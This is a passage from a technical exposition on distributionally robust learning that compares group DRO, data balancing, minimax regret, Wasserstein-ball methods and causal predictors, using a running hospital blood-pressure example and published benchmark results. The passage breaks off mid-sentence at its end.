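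Every mixture of the three hospitals has E[A²] ≤ 1, so group DRO gives no guarantee for a hospital with A = 3. There, a slope of 1.5 has a risk of 3.5, which is lower than pooled ERM's 4.4 but well above the causal coefficient's 2.

### Large networks need regularisation

Group DRO initially did little for large networks because they can fit every training image. The training loss is then near zero for every group, including the worst, so there is nothing left for the group weights to correct. On Waterbirds, an ordinary ERM network correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy on the worst group was only 60%.

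Sagawa and colleagues concluded that the network must not fit the training data perfectly. They tried a much stronger penalty on large parameters and, separately, stopping the training early. Worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent, was as follows for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the smallest group is blond men:

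| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 |

Regularisation on its own made ERM worse. A network that cannot fit every example must make some errors, and under ERM they fall in the smallest group, where they raise the average loss least. The last row is the fairest comparison, since the middle rows show ERM under settings that suit group DRO. In that row, average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA.

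Even with the strong penalty, small groups remain easier to overfit. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss during training, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant to tune. The term raises the loss of small groups the most, so the algorithm gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

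### Simpler ways to balance groups

If the problem is that some groups are small, one can also balance the data before training, by discarding cases from large groups or giving small groups more weight. A modeller without group labels can still balance the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares discarding cases from large classes, repeating cases from small ones, and giving small classes more weight.

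Like most work on the problem, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* measures success by the lowest accuracy in any group.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested the balancing of groups against group DRO. They gave every method the same search over 50 random combinations of settings. They also used MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are a misleading clue, and CivilComments, where it detects toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy in per cent was:

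| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Giving small groups more weight | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding cases from large groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, discarding cases leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet it did slightly better than group DRO and made training several times faster. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* offers an explanation for one kind of linear classifier.

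That 2022 paper considers classifiers whose boundary depends on the most extreme cases. When extreme values are common, a large group contains more of them, which pushes the boundary towards the small group. Making the groups equal in size removes this imbalance.

Plain ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds in this table but only 63.7% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, so much of the original advantage of group DRO seems to have come from tuning. But the tuning used group labels, because Idrissi and colleagues selected the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they selected by average accuracy instead, the methods lost 10 to 24 points. If group labelling is expensive, the validation data should be labelled first.

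Later comparisons do not always tune the methods equally. For Waterbirds, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 87.6% for reweighting, which matches the figure from Idrissi and colleagues, and 91.4% for group DRO, which matches the figure from Sagawa and colleagues. In the experiments that tuned both methods the same way, reweighting scored half a point higher.

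Recent results for group DRO are mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared it with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network. Group DRO generally corrected the models more, probably because it can change all the parameters, but it took longer to train. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes a method that weights individual images and needs group labels only for validation. In the paper's own experiments, this method matches or exceeds several methods that use group labels for all the training data.

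Reweighting known groups also leaves some shifts uncovered, because it changes only the groups' shares and holds the distribution within each group fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. Splitting the groups further is not always possible, because they soon become too small. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that this problem gets worse with several misleading clues. Four yes-or-no clues and two classes make 32 groups.

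### When the noisiest group decides

Group DRO compares groups by their total risk, and a group can have a high risk simply because its outcomes are hard to predict. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, splits the risk in environment e into two parts:

R_e(β) = μ_e(β)² + σ_e²(β)

Here μ_e is the average error in the environment and σ_e² is the variance of the errors. In the running example, a hospital with shift a has μ² = a²(β − 1)² and σ² = (β − 2)² + 1. The shift affects only μ².

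Suppose the unshifted hospital measures organ damage with an old device, which adds independent noise with variance 3 to the outcome. Its risk becomes (β − 2)² + 4. This is higher than the risk at the shifted hospitals for every slope between 1 and 2, so group DRO minimises only the unshifted hospital's risk and returns slope 2. That lowers the risk there from 4.25 to 4 and raises it at the shifted hospitals from 1.5 to 2. Pooled ERM still returns slope 1.6, because the extra noise adds the same amount to the average loss at every slope, and so it protects against the shift better than group DRO does.

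Most of the risk for patients at the noisy hospital comes from the device, and no slope can reduce that part. One could defend this result because these patients do get the worst forecasts, but a better device would help them far more than a model fitted only to their data.

### Regret instead of risk

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting what no model could avoid. The regret of a model under a distribution P is its risk minus the lowest risk that any model of the same form has there:

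Regret(β; P) = R(β; P) − min over b of R(b; P)

Minimax regret chooses the model whose largest regret over the set is smallest. Two distributions illustrate the difference, one that always produces 0.1 and one that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict the value, and it can only predict 0.3 or 0.6.

| Prediction | Risk, constant 0.1 | Risk, 0 or 1 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
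|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6 to save 0.03 on the noisy distribution, at a cost of 0.21 on the other. Minimax regret picks 0.3.

In the example with the old device, the regret of the unshifted hospital is (β − 2)², however noisy the device is. The regret of the shifted hospitals, whose best slope is 1.5, is 2(β − 1.5)². A slope of about 1.71 minimises the larger of these two regrets. The last column of the next table adds a new hospital with A = 3 and a modern device.

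| Method | Slope | Risk, unshifted with old device | Risk, A = ±1 | Risk, A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 1.6 | 4.16 | 1.52 | 4.40 |
| Group DRO | 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Minimax regret | 1.71 | 4.09 | 1.59 | 5.59 |

Minimax regret avoids the error that noise causes in group DRO, but it protects less against a strong shift than pooled ERM does. It compares the model's loss at each hospital with the loss of the best model for that hospital, which has slope 2 for the unshifted hospital. Low regret at every hospital is a reasonable aim when future hospitals will resemble the known ones, but it is a poor substitute for a set that includes stronger shifts.

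Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a case in which DRO selects a better model than minimax regret does. The first model has a risk of 0.5 under one distribution and 0.9 under another. The second has a risk of just over 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.4 under the other. Regret under the first distribution is measured against a third model, which has risks of 0 and 1. Minimax regret selects the first model because its largest regret is 0.5, while the second model's is slightly more. DRO selects the second model, which is almost as good under the first distribution and far better under the other.

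Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) show in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* that, for squared loss, minimising the largest regret is the same as minimising the largest squared distance from the true average outcome for given inputs, provided the allowed models include that average. The method of Agarwal and Zhang first fits a separate model to every distribution in the set, so its computation grows with the number of groups. Hastings and colleagues propose an equivalent objective that needed less computation in their experiments with neural networks.

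Subtracting a reference risk removes only noise that is the same for every model. If salt intake also varied between patients within one hospital, the variance of the errors there would include (β − 1)² times the variance of intake. Londschien notes that a fixed reference cannot cancel this term, because it depends on the slope β. His method, CVaR anchor regression, instead reweights only the squared average errors, so a hospital gets no extra weight just for being noisy.

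## Sets that move the data points: Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that results from moving the training points a limited distance on average. These distributions can include blood pressure readings that no training patient had, which reweighting cannot produce. The ball's radius has the same units as the data, so it is easier to interpret than the radius of a divergence ball.

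### Distance as the cost of moving probability

One can picture a distribution as a pile of sand. Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to reshape one pile into another. If moving a unit of probability from z to z′ costs c(z, z′), the optimal transport cost between P and Q is

D(P, Q) = inf over π of E_π[ c(Z, Z′) ]

Here π is a transport plan, a joint distribution in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. It specifies how much probability moves from each point z to each point z′. The Wasserstein distance of order p, written W_p, uses the cost ‖z − z′‖^p and takes the p-th root of the result. The Wasserstein ball of radius r around P contains every Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ r.

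Suppose half the patients in one group have a reading of 0 and half have 1, while in a second group half have 1 and half have 2. We can turn the first group into the second by raising every reading by 1, or by moving the 0s to 2 and leaving the 1s alone. The average distance moved is 1 under both plans, but the root-mean-square distance is 1 under the first and 1.41 under the second. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for both order 1 (average) and order 2 (root-mean-square). The KL divergence of the second group from the first is infinite, because nobody in the first group has a reading of 2.

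This difference matters even when no shift occurs. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, a KL ball around a finite sample never contains a continuous true distribution, but a Wasserstein ball with a large enough radius does.

The order of the Wasserstein distance must be high enough to keep the worst-case average loss finite. Suppose all the training data lie at zero and the loss is z². With an order-1 budget of r, the opponent can move a fraction r/d of the probability to distance d. The average loss is then (r/d) · d² = r · d, which grows without limit as d increases. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this example to show that their convergence result fails for losses that grow faster than linearly. Under order 2, the opponent can move only a fraction r²/d² that far, so the average loss is r² whatever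 d is. The rest of this section therefore uses order 2 for squared loss, with r limiting the root-mean-square distance.

### A price on distance

According to Kuhn and colleagues, Pflug and Wozabal applied sets of this kind to portfolio selection as early as 2007. The obstacle was computation, since the ball contains infinitely many distributions and the available methods could not guarantee finding the worst one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many losses the problem reduces to a finite convex program, which standard software can solve. The main step is a dual form of the worst-case risk over an order-1 ball around n training points z₁, …, zₙ:

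sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ · r + (1/n) · Σᵢ sup over z of [ ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ ] }

The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance. For a given λ, the opponent moves each point to wherever the increase in loss, minus the penalty for the move, is largest. A very high λ keeps every point where it is, while one that is too low lets the points together move further than the budget allows. The minimising λ lies between these extremes, so the opponent uses the budget where a unit of distance adds the most loss.

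Once λ is fixed, the opponent can choose each point's new position separately, so a search over all distributions in the ball becomes n searches over positions and one over λ. For order 2, r² replaces r and the squared distance replaces the distance. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) proves the same duality for general transport costs and for central distributions other than a sample, such as that of a hospital's whole population.

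### Squared loss when only the inputs move

A transport cost can also forbid certain moves. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, make the cost infinite whenever the outcome changes, so the opponent can move X but not Y. For a linear model with one input and squared loss, their result for the worst-case risk is

( √R(β) + r|β| )²

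where R(β) is the ordinary risk. The dual shows where this comes from. Take a patient with error e = Y − βX. Moving the reading by Δ changes the error to e − βΔ, so at price λ the opponent maximises

(e − βΔ)² − λΔ²

If λ is below β², this has no upper limit. If λ is above β², the best move is Δ = −βe/(λ − β²), and the maximum is e² · λ/(λ − β²). Averaging over patients turns the dual into

min over λ > β² of { λr² + R(β) · λ/(λ − β²) }

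The minimum is at λ = β² + |β| · √R(β)/r, and inserting this value gives the formula.

With slope 2 in the unshifted hospital and r = 0.6, the Lagrange multiplier is 7.33 and the worst-case change in a reading is −0.6e. If a patient has one unit more damage than the model predicts, the reading falls by 0.6, which lowers the forecast by 1.2 and raises the error to 2.2. Every error grows by the same factor, so the risk rises from 1 to 2.2² = 4.84.

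### Regularisation as protection against moved inputs

Minimising the worst-case risk is the same as minimising its square root, √R(β) + r|β|. This is the root-mean-square error plus a penalty on the size of the slope, and such penalties are a standard remedy for overfitting. With several inputs, |β| becomes a norm of the coefficient vector, and the norm depends on how one measures the distance between points:

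| Distance between inputs | Penalty on the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Largest change in any single input | Sum of their absolute values |
| Euclidean distance | Square root of the sum of their squares |

The penalty in the first row gives the square-root lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy prove similar results for two classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines, using an order-1 distance. For both, the worst-case loss is the average training loss plus r times the norm.

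Using one of these penalties therefore means solving a DRO problem, with the size of the penalty as the radius of the ball. This explains why the penalties help against small errors in the inputs. It also means that, for these models, the ball gives no more protection than a penalty does. But the equivalence depends on letting points move anywhere. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) notes that the problem becomes intractable when the ball contains only distributions on a closed and bounded set, although an efficient decomposition algorithm can still address it.

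### From slope 2 to slope 0

In the unshifted hospital, R(β) = (β − 2)² + 1, so the robust predictor minimises

√( (β − 2)² + 1 ) + r|β|

For a positive slope, setting the derivative to zero gives β = 2 − r/√(1 − r²). The best slope falls to zero at r = 2/√5, or about 0.894, and remains zero for every larger radius. The last column of the table gives the risk in a hospital where diet has raised all readings by 3.

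| Radius r | Best slope | Worst-case risk in the ball | Ordinary risk | Risk at A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 4 | 1.56 | 2.13 |
| 0.707 | 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 4.84 | 2.78 | 3.78 |
| 0.894 or more | 0 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

A modest radius helps a great deal against the diet shift, and at r = 0.707 the method returns the causal coefficient. As the radius grows further, the coefficient goes past 1, and eventually the model ignores blood pressure. That model is worse than OLS in both the shifted and unshifted hospitals.

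The ball's opponent can change a patient's reading but not the damage. Moving X by Δ therefore changes the error by −βΔ, so only slope 0 is immune. Under a diet shift a, damage rises with the readings, so the error changes by (1 − β)a and only slope 1 is immune. The hospital with A = 3 is outside the ball at any radius, because its patients have more damage on average and the opponent cannot change damage.

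The path passes through the causal coefficient of 1 only because the confounder makes the OLS slope too large. If the noise terms had a covariance of −0.5 instead of 1, OLS would give a slope of 0.5, and increasing the penalty would only move it further from 1, until it reached 0. Even if some radius works well at a shifted hospital, a larger one may not protect against stronger shifts.

Letting the outcome move as well brings the diet shift into the ball, but it does not solve the problem. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy show that with Euclidean distance the worst-case risk becomes (√R(β) + r · √(1 + β²))². Moving every patient by 3 in both X and Y is a move of 4.24, so a ball of that radius contains the hospital with A = 3. The slope with the lowest worst-case risk over this ball is 0.21, and its risk at that hospital is about 9.8. Slope 1 has a risk of only 2 there, but its worst-case risk is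 about 55, compared with 41 for slope 0.21. These worst cases come from distributions in which X and Y move in opposite directions, much as the worst cases in the previous section's KL ball came from extra noise.

### Where leaving the outcome behind is right

Some changes in X do leave Y unchanged. A blood pressure cuff that reads too high doesn't affect a patient's organs, and a model for hospitals with unreliable cuffs should rely less on the readings. Even then, the ball's worst case is more harmful than ordinary measurement error, because the opponent lowers the readings of exactly those patients who have more damage than predicted, whereas a cuff's errors don't depend on damage. If the new readings contain independent errors with variance r², the risk is R(β) + r²β² and the best slope is 2/(1 + r²), which is 1.11 at r = 0.894 and stays above zero for every r.

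Image classifiers give another example. As Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) recall in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, changes to pixel values that people cannot see can drastically alter a classifier's output. The correct label stays the same, so here the outcome should stay behind. The usual defence is adversarial training, which lets an opponent move each training input by up to a fixed distance ε and then fits the model to the moved inputs:

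min over β of E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(β; X + Δ, Y) ]

This is DRO over a Wasserstein ball of order ∞, which limits how far any data point can move, instead of the average distance moved. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the equivalence and credits it to two earlier papers, and *Adversarial flows* (2024) formulates it with a distance that forbids any movement in Y. The equivalence also implies some protection against data tampered with before training. *Better Safe Than Sorry* shows that if the tampered distribution is within ε of the clean one, the adversarial risk on the tampered data is an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the clean data.

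*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) compares an opponent who can move each data point by at most a fixed distance with one who can shift the whole distribution within a Wasserstein ball. Only the second can move some points further by moving others less. The same distinction appears in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022). Robust regression is equivalent to the square-root lasso when the limit applies to each input variable across all data points, and to adversarial training when it applies to each data point.

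For the linear model, moving each reading by up to ε can raise the absolute error from |e| to as much as |e| + ε|β|. The slope still falls to zero, but at a larger ε. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that the zero model is optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X and y hold the training inputs and outcomes. With one input, this ratio is the absolute value of the average of XY, divided by the average of |Y|. In the unshifted hospital the ratio is 1.12, and the slope passes 1 before that, at ε = 0.76.

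Neural networks have no such formulas. A common approach, introduced by Sinha and colleagues in 2017, fixes the penalty λ instead of the radius. The algorithm moves each training case in several small steps to increase the loss minus λ times the squared distance from its original position, then updates the model on the moved case. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this method is a special case of sampling from the worst-case distribution. Their general version adds random noise to each step, so one training case can move to many different places. It also produces a series of intermediate distributions. If the final samples look unrealistic, the modeller can train on earlier ones without running the sampler again.

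### Are the balls too large?

Critics often object that Wasserstein balls make models too cautious. Wang and Wang (2022) warn in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* that an extremely large ball may give a bound far above the true risk. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find that the radius prescribed by their own theory is too conservative in practice.

Frogner and colleagues trained a robust logistic regression on 20 cases from a breast cancer dataset and gradually enlarged the ball. At a radius much smaller than the distance between the training and test data, the model already gave every patient a probability of 0.5, as a classifier does when all its coefficients are zero. The radius that worked best on the test data was about 1% of that distance. A ball large enough to guarantee anything about the test data would therefore have produced a useless model.

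Their remedy is to remove unrealistic distributions from the ball, keeping only those whose inputs match a large unlabelled sample and whose label shares lie within given limits. On 14 real datasets, this often gave useful classifiers and informative guarantees where the full ball gave neither. The remedy helps less with the problem in the running example. An opponent that may move only the readings, and must preserve their overall distribution, can still exchange readings between patients, and the best slope reaches zero at r = 1.05 instead of 0.894.

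Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that a Wasserstein ball with a single budget may contain "highly irrelevant" distributions, which are very unlikely to have produced the data but may strongly affect the expected loss. They divide the space into regions and give each its own budget, so the dual has one multiplier per region. With ten equally likely regions and an order-2 budget, an opponent who uses the whole budget in one region can move the points there about 3.2 times as far as one who must divide it equally among the regions. In their simulations, the local budgets could lead to better decisions than an ordinary ball. They set the budgets by computation and do not yet have analytical finite-sample guarantees.

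A more radical proposal comes from Fang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*. An integral probability metric measures how far two distributions differ by the largest difference between the averages of any function in a chosen class. If the class contains all functions with slopes of at most 1, the result is the order-1 Wasserstein distance. Fang and colleagues use only the losses of the models under consideration, and they limit only increases in loss. Their set contains every Q such that

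E_Q[ℓ(b; X, Y)] ≤ E_P[ℓ(b; X, Y)] + δ for every allowed b

together with a cap on the second moment of the data. This removes distributions that differ from the data in ways that matter to none of the models. The tolerance δ can also shrink much faster with more data than the theoretical radius of a Wasserstein ball in high dimensions. Fang and colleagues report better results than existing approaches for inventories with heavy-tailed demand and for regression with corrupted outliers.

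Those experiments concern unreliable samples, and the set seems less suited to distribution shift. In the running example, adding independent noise with variance δ to the outcome raises the risk of every slope by exactly δ, and the definition of the set rules out any larger increase. If the cap on the second moment permits this noise, the worst-case risk of every slope is its ordinary risk plus δ. The best slope is then always 2, and a more stable slope has no advantage. The set avoids the collapse to zero, but it doesn't protect against a shift to a saltier diet.

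Changing the transport cost is a more promising way to deal with such shifts. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes learning the ball's centre, radius and transport cost from the circumstances of each decision. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) proposes learning a matrix that makes the transport cost lower in some directions than in others, and adjusting the radius so that a finite-sample guarantee still holds.

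In the running example, the useful direction is the one in which X and Y rise by equal amounts. If points could move only along it, the penalty would be r|β − 1| instead of r|β|, and a larger radius would bring the slope closer to 1 but never past it. But a modeller who can specify that direction already knows β*, and cannot have learned it from the unshifted hospital's data alone.

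## Protection against shifts of any size: causal predictors

In the hospital example, only a slope of 1, the causal coefficient β*, protects a model against every diet shift. The modeller cannot determine this slope from the unshifted hospital's data alone, but can do so with data from several hospitals if they differ in the right way. Whether they do depends on how each variable is generated, so the modeller has to write that down first.

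### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) describes how each variable gets its value. Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, write it as one assignment per variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

A variable's parents are its direct causes. Uᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other assignments. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly. The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects.

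With K for kidney disease, the hospital example becomes

K := U_K

X := A + K

Y := X + K + U_Y

If both noise terms have variance 1, then η = K and ξ = K + U_Y, so Var η = 1, Var ξ = 2 and Cov(η, ξ) = 1, as before.

An intervention replaces one assignment and leaves the others unchanged. A saltier diet changes A, which is part of the assignment for X. A drug that fixed everyone's pressure at x would replace that whole assignment with X := x, and average damage would be x. But among patients in the unshifted hospital whose pressure happens to be x, average damage is 2x, because they also tend to have more kidney disease.

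### The robust risk as the limit on the shift grows

Suppose that the diet shift satisfies E[A²] ≤ M. The risk of a given slope never falls as E[A²] rises, so the worst case uses the whole allowance. Putting M in place of E[A²] in the earlier risk formula and rearranging gives

R_rob(β; M) = (1 − β)²(1 + M) + 2(1 − β) + 2

| Slope | M = 0 | M = 9 | M = 99 | M = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (OLS) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
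| 1.1 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 2.80 | 101.8 |
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only slope 1 keeps the robust risk bounded as M grows. Slope 1.1 is slightly better than slope 1 for moderate shifts, but its risk grows without limit as M does. In practice, nobody can estimate β* exactly. If the estimate is off by δ, the robust risk contains the term δ²M, so an estimated causal coefficient protects only against shifts that are small compared with 1/δ.

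With several inputs, β and β* are vectors, and M is a matrix that limits the shift in every direction. Kostin and colleagues derive the robust risk

(β* − β)ᵀ(Σ_η + M)(β* − β) + 2(β* − β)ᵀΣ_ηξ + Var ξ

where Σ_η is the covariance matrix of η and Σ_ηξ holds the covariances between η and ξ. If M grows in every direction, β* is again the only candidate.

By the formula, the risk at β* is Var ξ, whatever the shift. On unshifted data, the best linear model has the lower risk Var ξ − Σ_ηξᵀ Σ_η⁻¹ Σ_ηξ. The difference is the extra risk that β* carries on unshifted data in return for its protection. It equals the part of the variance of ξ that the inputs could have predicted, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the hospital example. Without a hidden confounder or any other link between η and ξ, the difference is zero and OLS finds β*.

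### The argument for other models and losses

Nicolai Meinshausen connected causality with worst-case risk in *Causality from a distributional robustness point of view* (2018), as did Peter Bühlmann in *Invariance, causality and robustness* (2020). Visentin and Cheridito prove a version that holds for any loss and does not require a linear model. They consider all distributions in which

1. the outcome depends on its parents exactly as it did in training, and
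2. the parents take only values that were possible in training.

Let h* be the predictor that fits the training distribution best among those that use only the parents. Then no predictor, including those that use every input, has a smaller worst-case loss over this set.

To see why, suppose kidney disease plays no role and the records also contain a urine test whose result depends on the damage. A model h that uses both blood pressure and the test will have a lower loss than h* in training. But for any hospital in the set, the opponent can choose another with the same pressures and damage, where the test results are unrelated to the patient. For each fixed test result, h is a function of pressure alone, and no function of pressure has a lower loss than h*. The loss of h at the second hospital is therefore at least the loss of h* at the first.

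The theorem does not cover every shift. If no training patient had a reading above 3, it does not apply to patients who do. Visentin and Cheridito point out that an earlier theorem for squared loss, which theirs generalises, needs the same restriction. In the linear example, protection against arbitrarily high readings comes from assuming that the line continues. The theorem also requires the records to contain every parent of the outcome, so it does not cover a hidden confounder. Protection in that case also relies on the assumed linear form.

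### When the outcome or the confounder shifts

The robust-risk formula assumes that nothing shifts the outcome or the hidden confounder directly. Suppose instead that kidney disease is more common at a new hospital, so that the average of K rises by h. Readings then rise by h and damage by 2h, and the risk becomes

(β − 2)²(1 + h²) + 1

At h = 3, slope 1 has a risk of 11 and slope 2 has a risk of 1. Slope 2 now withstands a shift of any size, and the causal slope does not. If diet and kidney disease can both shift without limit, the average error is (1 − β)a + (2 − β)h, and no slope keeps it bounded.

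A direct shift in the outcome can also mislead the modeller when it accompanies a shift in the input. Suppose that hospitals with saltier diets also treat their patients more, so that a diet shift of a comes with a treatment that lowers damage by a/2. The risk is then

(β − 2)² + 1 + a²(β − ½)²

| Slope | Risk at A = 3, with treatment | Risk at A = 3, without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 5.50 |
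| 1 (causal) | 4.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 (OLS) | 21.25 | 10.00 |

A slope of 0.5 is the stable choice as long as treatment follows diet. It is not the effect of blood pressure on damage, and it loses its advantage once a hospital's patients have the diet but not the treatment.

In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) simulate a similar case with two inputs. The first causes the outcome, with a coefficient of 1. The second is caused by the outcome, so its causal coefficient is 0. Both inputs and the outcome shift between the two training environments. As the penalty for instability grows, the estimated coefficients approach 0.44 and −0.92, far from the causal values. The second input is useful because it carries information about the direct shift in the outcome. Berarducci and colleagues conclude that stable prediction and causal estimation are separate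 goals, which coincide only under further assumptions.

### When the modeller knows the causes

If the records contain every parent of the outcome and the modeller knows which inputs they are, the causal predictor is an ordinary regression on those inputs. The remaining difficulty is getting enough data to fit it. A common remedy is to train a generative model on the sample and draw more cases from it, but these generated cases can look realistic and still ruin the regression.

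Visentin and Cheridito illustrate this with an input that is either +ε or −ε and an outcome equal to its sign, so the input predicts the outcome perfectly. Setting every input to zero moves each point by only ε, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and new distributions is small when ε is small. But the input no longer helps predict the outcome, and the lowest possible squared loss rises from 0 to 1.

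They therefore measure closeness with the G-causal Wasserstein distance, where G is the graph. It allows only transport plans in which a variable's new position depends on its old position, its parents and independent noise. If two distributions are close in this distance, the lowest losses that a predictor based on the parents can reach on them are also close. Their generative model, a G-causal normalising flow, produces each variable from its parents and fresh noise. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training brings it close to the data in the new distance. In their experiments, it outperformed non-causal generative models at causal regression and at choosing an investment portfolio. However, the user has to supply the graph, so the flow doesn't help find the causes.

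### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable makes it possible to estimate β* despite a hidden confounder. It must shift the input, be independent of the noise, and affect the outcome only through the input. In the running example, the hospital a patient attends meets all three conditions. The estimate takes two steps:

1. Predict the input from the instrument. Here this gives the average readings of the three hospitals, −1, 0 and 1.
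2. Regress the outcome on these predictions. Average damage is also −1, 0 and 1, so the slope is 1.

Kidney disease drops out because it is equally common at every hospital. With several inputs, the hospitals must differ in as many independent directions as there are coefficients. Three hospitals provide two independent differences in averages, which is enough to estimate at most two coefficients. If the hospitals hardly differ, the method divides one small number by another, so the estimate is very noisy.

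The data may not show that an instrument is invalid. If treatment follows diet as before, the hospital averages are (−1, −½), (0, 0) and (1, ½). They lie exactly on a line, and the method returns 0.5 with no sign of a problem. Recognising the problem requires knowing that the hospitals differ in their treatments.

### Second moments and causal regularisation

Environments can also differ in ways that averages miss. If salt intake varies a lot between patients at one hospital but its average is normal, the average readings reveal nothing. The causal Dantzig, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses second moments instead. It looks for the coefficient at which the average product of input and error is the same in every environment. For one input and two environments, the solution is

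β = (difference in E[XY]) / (difference in E[X²])

The unshifted hospital has E[X²] = 1 and E[XY] = 2, while the hospital with A = 1 has E[X²] = 2 and E[XY] = 3. Dividing the difference in E[XY] by the difference in E[X²] gives an estimate of 1/1 = 1. But the hospitals with A = −1 and A = +1 have identical second moments, so the same calculation gives 0/0 for this pair, although their averages are enough for the instrumental-variable estimate.

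Causal regularisation moves gradually from OLS towards this solution. The version by Berarducci and colleagues takes two environments and minimises their average risk plus γ/2 times a penalty on the distance from the causal Dantzig. With the unshifted hospital and the one with A = 1, the penalty is (β − 1)² and the resulting slope is

(5 + γ)/(3 + γ)

which is 1.67 at γ = 0 and 1.17 at γ = 9, and approaches 1 as γ grows. Earlier versions needed one unshifted environment and a linear data-generating process. Berarducci and colleagues need neither for their worst-case guarantee, which covers new environments with limited second moments. The limit is causal only if two further conditions hold:

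1. the average outcome for given parents follows the same linear function in every environment, and
2. the average product of each input and the error of the causal predictor is also the same.

The first test of the method used human retinal cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time, and predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. One training environment had 11,485 untreated cells, and the other had 1,120 cells in which one of four predictor genes was suppressed. Cross-validation on the training environments set γ. OLS had lower error than the method in about 75% of 417 new suppression experiments, but in only 23% when training used 100 cells from each environment.

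Most of the differences were small, but causal regularisation avoided some of the largest errors in both settings. Its advantage in small samples may partly come from regularisation in general, since many penalties help when data are scarce. Berarducci and colleagues compared it only with OLS here, so their results do not show how much of the advantage is specific to causal regularisation. The guarantee covered fewer than half of the 417 experiments in the large-sample test, according to their approximate classification.

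The second test used a light tunnel, a physical device with a known causal graph. Five of its 17 recorded variables directly affect the infrared reading at one sensor. Berarducci and colleagues formed 1,378 pairs from 53 environments and tested which variables mattered to each fitted model. Cross-validation chose a positive γ for 857 pairs:

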